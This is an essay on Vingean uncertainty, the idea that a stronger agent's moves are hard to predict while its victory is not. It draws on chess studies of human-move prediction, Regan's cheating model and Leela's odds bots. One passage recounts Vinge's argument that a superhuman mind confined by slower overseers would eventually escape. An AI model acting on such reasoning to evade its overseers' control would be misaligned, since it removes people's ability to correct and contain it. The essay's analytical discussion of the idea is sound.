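# Vingean Uncertainty: Predicting That a Stronger Agent Will Win Without Predicting Its Moves

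## The observation and where it comes from

Vingean uncertainty is being unable to predict what a more capable agent will do next while being confident of the outcome. In the usual example, a club chess player facing a world champion can be nearly sure of losing but have little idea which piece the champion will move next. The agent can be a person or a program, and the idea also applies outside games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had encountered it as a difficulty in writing fiction.

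In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considered what it means to believe that someone is clever. He imagined Garry Kasparov, for many years the world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster whom he called "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was far too weak a player to see any difference between their levels. If asked to predict either man's next move, he could only have looked for the best move he himself could find, so in any given position he would have given the same answer for both. Yet he believed that Kasparov was the better player, and he asked what that belief led him to expect that he would not have expected otherwise.

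His answer was the end of the game, where the final position will fall into one of three classes: wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G (resigning counts as a legal move that leads to a loss). Believing that Kasparov is stronger means putting more probability on the class of Kasparov wins, and the stronger one thinks he is, the more probability one puts there. Each class contains an enormous number of positions, so the forecast is very vague about the final board. It can still be wrong, because an enormous number of other positions would refute it.

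The essay's second example involves no opponent. Yudkowsky is in an unfamiliar city, and a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, let alone the whole route. He is still confident enough of arriving to get into the car with a flight about to leave. He would make the same prediction if the drive started across town, even though the turns would be completely different.

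This is odd compared with ordinary forecasting. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and computing forward step by step. Some predictions don't require working through every step. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, we can tell without picturing each turn that it will show heads after a hundred minutes, but we can tell just as easily which face it will show at minute 37. Yudkowsky's knowledge of his friend lets him predict the last step and almost none of the steps in between. He knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

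Some early commenters on the original blog version of *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed. One observed that a pinball always ends up in the hole, whatever it hits on the way down, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another said there was nothing strange here, because every control system behaves like this. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without being able to say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

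The thermostat is a good comparison because, like the driver and Kasparov, it adjusts its actions to produce a result, so the result holds steady while the actions vary with circumstances. The pinball is a worse comparison. As a third commenter replied, someone who knew the odds of every bounce could calculate that the ball reaches the bottom without considering where it is "trying" to go. Yudkowsky could not calculate a win for Kasparov from his odds for Kasparov's moves alone. He also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

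### From a rejected story to a definition

Vinge told the story behind the name in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes it at length. Arbital is a now archived website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. Vinge thought the important story would be the sequel to his "Bookworm, Run!", about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

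Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, show them as children or in disguise, or wait until they are senile, an option Campbell had not mentioned. He thought the problem extended beyond fiction, because extrapolation breaks down once there are minds greater than ours. His example was that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated as diligently as they could had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

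Yudkowsky summarized the literary half of this in what Arbital lists as Vinge's Law, which says that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to think that well too. Yudkowsky allowed that authors can cheat to some extent. An author can introduce early on the tool that the hero will need later, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decree that a plan which merely sounds good will work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose. These tricks make a character look quick or lucky, but they can't supply a thought that is beyond the author. Any author can write that the genius wins, but it is hard to fill in the moves that lead to the win.

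In September 2007, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted views about the arrival of superhuman intelligence into three schools. He called one of them the Event Horizon and named Vinge as its advocate. Its strong claim is that you must play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, to know where it would play, and that the future after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence is therefore "absolutely unpredictable".

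The "thus" is unjustified, because the premise is only about moves but the conclusion is about everything. In the airport drive, someone predicts the outcome without being able to predict the moves. Vinge did not keep to the strong claim himself. In his 1993 essay, he argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman mind. He described being locked in your home by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, and he had little doubt that over some years of your own time you would come up with a way to escape. He did not say how you would escape, and his argument did not depend on the method.

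The later definition, in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, is that when we consider a sufficiently intelligent program, we become less confident that we can predict its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that we are "epistemically helpless" about beings smarter than ourselves. Even an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer something. Someone who found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that a capable designer had put them there to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The negative half of the definition, that we can't predict exact moves, is called Vinge's Principle, and the reasoning behind it is that anyone who could predict every move could play those moves themselves.

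Deep Blue is the running example on Arbital too. The machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, and in May 1997 it beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match that was not for the world title. (The summary line written by Yudkowsky (2015), in *Deep Blue*, has it taking the world championship from Kasparov in 1996. Kasparov won that year's match 4–2, as a reader pointed out underneath, and he remained champion until 2000.)

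Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, though they knew that it would try to win. Kasparov could not always foresee them either. One bishop move in the second game astonished him so much that he suggested human players might be helping the machine. However, the match is a poor example of predicting the winner, because most experts were confident but misjudged which player was stronger. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat recalled in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six.

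Today's chess programs are a clearer example. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use one on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They write that they could not predict the moves of the program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict the winner of a match against it. They add that the smarter an AI system acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward. In chess everyone knows that outcome because the rules fix it, but elsewhere someone has to find out what it is before they can make a definite forecast.

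### How to score a forecast

In each of these cases, a predictor (a person or a model) assigns probabilities to what an agent will do. A move, or step, is a single action by the agent, such as a chess move or a turn at an intersection. A trajectory is the whole sequence of moves. The outcome is the broad class of end states that matters to the agent, such as a win, a draw or a loss, or reaching the airport in time. Many trajectories lead to the same outcome, so a predictor can know the outcome without knowing the trajectory.

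A predictor's forecasts are calibrated when events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, a forecaster's 70% forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they cover. A predictor can be calibrated without knowing much. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a predictor that knows only the rules of chess can give each move a 5% probability. As Arbital notes, that predictor is certain to be calibrated, because Deep Blue will make exactly one of the 20 moves.

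A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky's companion post from October 2008, pointed out the same weakness using a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Someone who says "50% heads, 50% tails" before every toss is forecasting the coin badly but is still calibrated, because one of the two 50% forecasts comes true on every toss.

To reward knowledge, a score has to depend on how much probability the predictor gave to the thing that happened. Log loss does this. It is a penalty equal to −log₂ p, measured in bits, where p is that probability:

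- a predictor that gave the move actually played a probability of 1/2 pays −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit;
- a predictor that gave it 1/20 pays −log₂(1/20) ≈ 4.32 bits.

A lower loss is better, and the loss is zero only when the prediction gives the right answer a probability of 100%. With the biased coin, always predicting 50% gives a loss of 1 bit per toss, while predicting 99% heads gives an average loss of about 0.08 bits per toss. The log loss on a whole game is the sum of the losses on its moves, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

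We can quantify the puzzle about Mr. G using log loss. Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is stronger doesn't improve his score on any single move, since his forecasts for the two men are the same in every position. It does improve his score on the result. Suppose he gives 60% to a Kasparov win, 30% to a draw and 10% to a win for Mr. G. If Kasparov wins, his log loss is about 0.74 bits, compared with about 1.58 for someone with no opinion who gave each result one third.

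A language model is also a predictor, and its developers train it with this penalty. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the written record of a chess game, a token may be a move or part of one. The model is given the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes the log loss for the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received slightly more probability. It repeats this over a very large amount of text.

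Much of that text records the work of capable agents, including games, proofs and computer programs. Training has no separate penalty for mispredicting how their efforts turn out. If a chess record ends with the result, that result is only a token or two after a long series of moves, and those tokens count no more than any others.

This raises the questions of when someone who cannot predict the moves has good reason to be confident of the outcome, and what this difference in predictability means for a model scored on every move.

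## Why predicting every move would take the agent's own strength

Vinge's Principle, the negative half of Vingean uncertainty, rests on a short argument. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and illustrates it with Deep Blue. For any stronger chess player, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose you can name the stronger player's move in every position, within the time a game allows.
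2. Then you can make that move yourself whenever the position comes up.
3. If you make the stronger player's move every time, you play at least as well as the stronger player.
4. But you are the weaker player, so there must be positions in which you cannot name the move.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presented the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. He claimed only that precise and consistent prediction is impossible, and allowed that statistical prediction could still do better than chance.

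The supposition about "every position" covers far more than the games the stronger player has already played. You could memorize all of Kasparov's published games, but the first opponent who tried something new would put you in a position he had never faced. To play at his strength, you would need to know what he would play in any position your opponents steer you into.

The argument assumes that anyone who can name a move can also make it. This is true in chess, where anyone can push a piece, but not in sports. A tennis fan may know exactly where the champion is about to serve and still be unable to hit that serve. The argument therefore applies to skill in choosing actions but not to skill in carrying them out.

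The argument also holds only if the same moves bring the same results no matter who makes them. This is nearly true in chess, though an opponent might accept a draw offer from Kasparov that he would refuse from you. It is less true in a negotiation, where the same offer can succeed or fail depending on who makes it.

Even if we grant all of this, the argument shows only that you can't predict the stronger player's move in at least one position. It gives no reason to think that you will miss many of that player's moves.

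### How much time the predictor has

A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that, since Deep Blue is a program, we could presumably find out exactly what it will play by working through all its computations with pencil and paper. If so, the commenter thought, Deep Blue is faster than us but can't do anything we can't.

A person could work through Deep Blue's search by hand, given enough time. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, without sleeping, a person would need more than six years to examine that many, and over 1,100 years to repeat a search that took Deep Blue three minutes.

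The argument still holds, because a person who had 1,100 years to predict each move would also have 1,100 years to choose one, and at that pace would play as well as Deep Blue. But "weaker" has to mean weaker within a given amount of time and computation. The reader reached much the same view, and saw no reason to accept the principle for Deep Blue without time constraints.

A bounded predictor has limited computation, so it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. For example, someone with a printout of Deep Blue's program has all the information needed to determine its next move, but cannot work out the move before the clock runs out.

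Tools count as part of the predictor. In Arbital's version of the claim, whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A club player with a copy of the program on a laptop can easily predict its moves, and could also use them to beat everyone at a tournament. The player and the laptop together are as strong as the program, so the principle does not apply to them.

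It follows, according to Arbital, that if you build an agent that is better than you at choosing actions, you have to approve the design without knowing exactly which actions it will take. The same goes for an AI system that designs its own successor. In both cases, the designer needs some reason for confidence other than having checked each move.

### Moves that anyone can predict and moves that nobody can

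The condition about perfect play excludes games like tic-tac-toe. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and after that no agent can be stronger than they are.

Even if you play tic-tac-toe perfectly, you can't predict where another perfect player will start. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, so a perfect player can choose any of them. Matching an agent's strength is therefore not enough to predict its every move, even though predicting its every move would give you its strength.

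An agent that is hard to predict is not necessarily strong. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage about an AI system that looks for strategies in places where humans have trouble following. Its choices might surprise us even if it were less competent than we are overall.

At the other extreme, there are moves that anyone can predict. If a player in check has only one legal move, a beginner who knows the rules can name it with certainty, even if the player is Stockfish. Recaptures are nearly as easy. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models how people choose chess moves, gives an example in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017). Black has just taken a pawn, and White can take back with a pawn, a knight or a bishop. Stockfish rated all three as reasonable. In the 155 games in a large database that reached this position, White took back with the pawn 151 times, the knight four times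 and the bishop never.

Two moves later in the same game, Black had a much freer choice. In 683 of the database's 911 games with this position, Black played the engine's first choice, a pawn move. Another 94 players moved a rook, 91 moved a different pawn, 22 moved a bishop and 12 moved a knight. One of those 12 was Alexey Dreev, a former candidate for the world championship, who won his game. Stockfish rated all of these moves within about a third of a pawn of the best one.

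Log loss can measure the difference between the two positions. A predictor that knew these frequencies, but nothing about the individual players, would have an average log loss of about 0.17 bits on the recapture and about 1.3 bits on the later move. Being better at chess would not reduce the 1.3 bits. The predictor lacks information about the player's habits and which opening books they have read, which matters because the position is well known and many players will have reached it from memory.

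The argument still works in such positions if we require less than exact prediction. If you could always name a move as good as the stronger player's, you would be as strong as that player, even if half of your moves were different from theirs. So in at least some positions, a weaker player must not know which moves are good enough.

### Being right 90% of the time

A predictor that correctly predicts a strong player's move 90% of the time will miss about four moves in a game where the player makes 40. If the misses are independent, it will get the whole game right only about 1.5% of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 40 is about 0.015.

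We can't tell from this how well the predictor would play if it made the moves it predicted. If its four misses per game come in positions with several good moves, it may play as well as its target. But if it regularly misses the only move that avoids checkmate, it will lose almost every game to opponents who can take advantage. Most moves in a chess game are fairly easy to guess, so a weak player could get those right and still miss the few that decide the result.

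Agreement on moves is only loosely related to strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a family of models trained to predict the moves of online chess players at different levels. Chess strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. The Maia models trained on players rated around 1100 and around 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions. Yet the two groups of players are 800 points apart, enough for the stronger side to win nearly every game. The difference in strength has to come from the remaining positions, and probably from only some of those.

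The same researchers tested how well Stockfish predicted human moves when they limited how many moves ahead it could look. The versions that looked 11, 13 and 15 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) chose the same moves as human players at almost identical rates, although they differed considerably in strength.

Vinge's Principle is therefore compatible with a weak player predicting a strong player's moves with any accuracy below 100%. We have to measure how accurate weak predictors are in practice.

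### Are stronger players harder to predict?

As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy suggests expecting surprise in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. If that is right, a fixed predictor should do worse as the players it predicts get stronger. The Maia models let us check this, because each was trained on players in a narrow range of ratings and can be tested on players outside that range.

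McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used games from Lichess, a free online chess site where the average rating was 1525 and about one player in ten was above 2000. They divided the players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and trained one model on 12 million games from each group. The models predicted moves without search, that is, without working out the consequences of candidate moves. Each group had a test set of about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

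Every Maia model predicted moves most accurately for players close to the level it was trained on, usually the group just above. The 1100 model peaked at 50.8% on players rated around 1200, and the 1900 model peaked at 52.9% on its own group. Accuracy fell on either side of the peak.

All the models were also more accurate when one move was clearly better than the rest, which fits the recapture example.

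In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) retested some of these models on a wider range of players, along with their own successor model and two chess engines, Stockfish and a strong version of Leela. Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The table gives the percentage of moves that each predictor got right.

| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | Players rated 1600–2000 | Players rated over 2000 |
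|---|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2, which is given both players' ratings | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |

As Yampolskiy's rule would suggest, the model trained on the weakest players becomes steadily less accurate as the players get stronger, losing 5.6 percentage points between the lowest group and the highest. Its probabilities get worse too. Tang and colleagues reported perplexity, another way of expressing log loss, on a separate test set. Converted to bits, the model's average loss rose from about 2.34 per move on the weakest group to about 2.59 on the strongest.

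But a drop of 5.6 points is small, considering how much better the strongest group plays. The model still predicted 45.9% of their moves, after learning only from players who would have almost no chance against them. That is slightly more than the 44.6% that Stockfish predicted, although Stockfish would beat everyone involved.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in the 1100 model's accuracy is due to strength. The model trained on 1900-rated players is 4.7 points worse on the weakest group than on the strongest. Vinge's Principle can't explain that, because this model was trained on better players than the ones it is predicting. Part of the explanation must be that people at different levels play differently, so a model trained on one group will do worse on any other. The 1100 model probably does worse on stronger players both because they play differently and because it can't work out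 what they see, and these results do not separate the two causes.

A newer study, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to doing so. It introduced Maia-3, which predicts human moves from the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves on a standard test set, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier model. It learned from players at every level, so its failures on strong players can't be explained simply by a lack of such players in its training data.

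The researchers distinguish two reasons a model may fail to predict a player's move. The player may be inconsistent, so that even an ideal predictor would often be wrong, or the player may have had good reasons that the model failed to find. The researchers think inconsistency is the main problem with weak players, whose moves are simple to model but so erratic that accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to work out.

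This claim rests partly on which changes improved the predictions. Making the model larger, so that it could do more computation on each position, improved predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. Showing it the previous positions helped mostly with weak players, presumably because a player's earlier moves reveal something about their habits. We would expect this pattern if the predictor's own limits kept it from predicting a strong player's moves, and I think it is better evidence for the idea behind Vinge's Principle than the falling accuracy of the 1100 model.

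However, accuracy does not keep rising with player strength. Maia-3's predictions got worse for players rated above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether an ideal predictor's accuracy would also fall. The model may not be strong enough to predict the best players. It may also have been trained on too few of their games, since such players are rare and the training procedure put everyone above 2600 into a single group.

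### Predicting from above

Regan's model predicts people's moves by relying on a chess program far stronger than they are. The program assigns a value to each legal move, and the model combines those values with a few numbers that describe the player's skill to produce a probability for every move. According to Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the model uses almost no other information about the game, not even what the pieces are or how the board is laid out. The programs it relies on were rated around 3500 when Magnus Carlsen was the only human rated above 2800.

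Vinge's Principle doesn't prevent prediction here, but the predictions are still far from exact. For the recapture described earlier, Regan's original model gave a player rated 2050 a 58% chance of taking with the pawn, 14% with the knight and 10% with the bishop. In the database, 97% took with the pawn and nobody took with the bishop. Regan explains that human players would call the bishop capture stupid because it lets Black exchange a knight for a valuable bishop. The engine's evaluations showed only a modest difference in value.

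He also examined 26,450 positions from games between players rated close to 2050. The players chose the engine's first choice in 12,388 of them, or 47%. His original model always gives that move the highest probability, whatever the player's rating, so it would also be right 47% of the time if it had to name a single move. Maia-2's 54% for strong Lichess players is higher, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of games had different time limits and rating systems. Being able to find better moves than a human would doesn't enable an engine to predict which weaker moves a human will find natural.

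The model is mainly used to detect cheating. It estimates how often a player with a given rating should match the engine's moves over many positions, which doesn't require predicting each move correctly. A player who matches them far more often may be getting help.

Good totals can hide bad individual forecasts, though. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics*, Regan described an expanded version of his model that matched players' overall behaviour much more closely than the original. But in one position, it gave practically no chance to a rook move that 94 of the 911 players had chosen. He compared this to timing 200 runners with a box of stopped watches. If the times on the watches happen to be spread out like the runners' real times, the overall results will look excellent even though no watch has measured anything.

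### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

So far the predictor's strength has been fixed, but people can learn. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford tested whether some of the best human players could learn to find moves that AlphaZero would play but they would not. They published the work first as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), and then in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

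The researchers began by looking for ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations when it chooses a move. The researchers contrasted the continuation it preferred with ones it judged worse, and searched for patterns of activity in the network that were consistently stronger in the preferred one. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

They then used two tests to discard most candidates. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI program improved faster at the relevant positions after seeing examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning that it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. To illustrate the concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero had chosen different moves, which would exclude obvious recaptures.

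In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but this was the only plan AlphaZero found that kept White's advantage.

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first looked for the best move in a set of positions without help. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. In the journal version's abstract, Schut and colleagues report that all four did better after seeing AlphaZero's moves, but they call the human study preliminary and acknowledge its small scale.

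The study describes no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from the second set being easier. The researchers did have a comparison for the AI student, which did not improve when they gave it examples based on a random pattern instead of a real concept. With only four grandmasters and no equivalent check, the study offers suggestive evidence at best that they learned AlphaZero's ideas.

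If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then part of AlphaZero's advantage over them is knowledge that people can learn from examples, rather than machine speed. We can't tell how large that part is, because the researchers picked concepts that had proved easy to teach. The grandmasters' learning wouldn't be a counterexample to Vinge's Principle, because a grandmaster who learns to predict AlphaZero's move in a certain kind of position can also play that move, and so has become a stronger player.

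## When the outcome can be predicted without the moves

Being unable to predict a player's moves is no reason to expect that player to win. Beginners are hard to predict too, and nobody backs them to beat a grandmaster on that account. Confidence in the outcome needs grounds of its own, and in the examples so far there have been four:

- you know what the agent is trying to bring about;
- the agent is much better at bringing it about than its opponents are at preventing it;
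- the outcome is a broad class of end states, which a great many trajectories reach;
- the agent can change its plans as events unfold.

Changing one of these at a time shows how much depends on each.

Suppose Kasparov is playing a young nephew and has decided to let the boy win. Someone who knows how strong Kasparov is but not what he has decided will be nearly certain, wrongly, that he will win, and the more highly they rate him, the more certain they will be. Strength makes a player more likely to get the result he wants, whatever that result is.

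Often the observer has to infer an agent's goal from its past actions. According to Arbital, if one short description covers what those actions led to, you can guess that this was the goal and expect more of the same, without knowing the next action. For Kasparov the description would be "wins at chess", which would hold at every tournament but fail against the nephew. Arbital adds that we may be surer of an agent's intermediate aims than of its final one. For example, if a couple put money aside every month, you can predict that their savings will grow without knowing whether they want a house or an early retirement.

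Now suppose Kasparov has to write down all his moves before the game starts and cannot change them. He knows as much chess as before and still wants to win, but a club player should beat him easily. Within about ten moves he would be giving away pieces or making illegal moves, because he chose his moves without seeing the replies.

Being able to correct mistakes makes a driver much more likely to arrive. If a driver has to get through 20 junctions and has a 5% chance of taking a wrong turning at each, the chance of a perfect drive is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A driver who follows a fixed list of turns and never notices a mistake will arrive only about 36% of the time. A driver who notices mistakes and turns round will nearly always arrive, a few minutes late. Yudkowsky could trust his friend to reach the airport partly because the friend did not need to get every turn right.

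A broad outcome is also easier to predict than a narrow one. "Kasparov will win" covers many final positions, and each detail you add to the forecast rules some of them out. Knowing that he is strong gives you some reason to think he will win within 60 moves, hardly any to think he will win with a rook on the seventh rank, and none to expect any particular final position. To predict the exact position, you would need to know most of the moves that led to it.

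Finally, some tasks don't allow a large advantage, however capable the agent is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, from tasks so hard that no amount of intelligence would make anyone good at them. Their main example of a hard task is long-range weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. After about ten days, they write, simulations predict the weather less well than historical averages for the same place.

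If errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast last only about ten days longer, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by about a thousand. So if a superhuman planner has to set the date of an outdoor wedding a year ahead, its intelligence gives us little reason to expect sunshine. It could choose a month that is usually dry, since long-run weather statistics are still predictable, but people can do that too.

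Heninger and Johnson's argument applies best to plans that the agent has to settle in advance. A helicopter pilot can't predict the gusts ten minutes from now, but can still land on the pad by responding to each one as it comes.

### How big a lead is big enough

In chess, the Elo formula puts a number on the advantage. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

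E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Rearranging this gives E/(1 − E) = 10^(D/400), so every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

The last column of the table shows how uncertain the result remains. It gives the average log loss of a predictor that knows the ratings and uses the formula, in a game with no draws.

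| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Ratio of expected scores | Average log loss on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 0.08 bits |

With a lead of 200 rating points, the result of a single game is still almost as uncertain as a coin toss, but with a lead of 800 it is nearly certain. For comparison, the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players had an average loss of more than 2 bits per move.

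An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the probability of winning. A score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The formula does not distinguish between these results, but the difference matters when predicting whether a particular game will be a win.

A modest rating lead is enough to predict the winner of a long match. If a player with a 200-point lead plays 21 independent games with no draws, that player will win the majority about 99.5% of the time. There are far more ways to win at least 11 of the games than to win one particular game, and the stronger player has time to recover from a bad day.

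An observer who can't predict the moves of a game can still predict the winner when one player is much stronger. The weaker player will make mistakes, and the stronger player will take advantage of them, whatever they are. When the players are evenly matched, the result depends on particular moves, perhaps an oversight on move 31. The observer can't foresee those moves and so can't predict the result either.

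Evenly matched players can still have a predictable result if neither makes mistakes, as in tic-tac-toe.

### Playing without a queen

The Elo formula applies to games that start with all the pieces on the board. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces, which can make the weaker player the favorite.

In the 2023 blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal described playing Stockfish 14 with the program at a handicap. The blogger was rated around 1100 and the program around 3549. For a game without the handicap, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million, and titotal thought the real chance was probably lower.

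Stockfish lost to titotal in nine games out of ten when it played without its queen. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed another 30 or so to get a win. Titotal lost every game when Stockfish was missing only a knight.

The strategy was to avoid terrible blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal started the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make the score 27 to 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50%. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces left to set traps with. The missing rook was less of a handicap because rooks usually stay in the corner until late in the game. By the time titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish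 had often won back most of the difference.

The experiment was a reply to the argument that fighting a superintelligence is like playing a grandmaster, in that you should expect to lose whatever the details of the fight. Titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, and that there will always be some disadvantage too great for intelligence to overcome. Titotal acknowledged that the experiment doesn't show how great that disadvantage would have to be outside chess.

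Even within chess, the result depended heavily on the choice of Stockfish. The program chooses moves assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so it does not favor moves that would confuse an amateur. A grandmaster giving odds would look for such moves, so titotal suspected that one might do better than Stockfish.

A group of programmers has since built bots for odds chess from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program called Leela earlier. One of these bots, LeelaQueenOdds, uses a neural network trained to play without a queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that LeelaQueenOdds had played 697,911 games on Lichess by 6 December 2025. He added that a human needed to be nearly as strong as an International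 Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with it in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game.

International Masters are typically rated around 2400, so the same handicap now requires a player more than 1,000 points stronger than titotal. Some of this difference is due to time limits. Kaufman estimated from results at rook odds that strong players perform about 600 points better in slow games than in blitz. If the same were true at queen odds, the break-even point in a slow game would be around 1800, still far above titotal's level. The bot has also improved since those games. It switched to a larger network on the day of that count, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that this added about 50 points against other bots.

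The next table shows how Leela's bots have done against much stronger opponents. The results come from the Jerusalem report, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Leela plays without | Speed | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | Bullet (about a minute each) | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
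| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |

Playing without one of its rooks, Leela scored about 75% against the top-50 grandmasters. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated 195 points above their opponents.

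Titled players played more than 400 games against the queen-for-knight bot at that speed, and only Xiong finished ahead. Even he lost more games than he won on his first day. Leela's losses lasted over 70 moves on average, so even players who were winning had many chances to make a mistake. In the slow games in Jerusalem, every human who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, while some who lost scored over 90%.

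Much of the bots' progress has come from no longer treating the opponent as perfect. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a way for them to look ahead without assuming that the opponent will always find the best reply. At queen odds, with 800 positions examined per move, this raised the win rate from about 35% to 58%. The odds bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online. These gains came from a slightly different goal, beating a fallible opponent from a bad position, rather than from new knowledge of the rules or faster hardware.

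Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% despite the odds, so the bot often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, and stronger ones play on. As a result, the rook-odds bot performed at a 2417 level against the titled players in Jerusalem but only 2321 overall. Someone who thought the bot always played for a win would overestimate how often it beats weak players.

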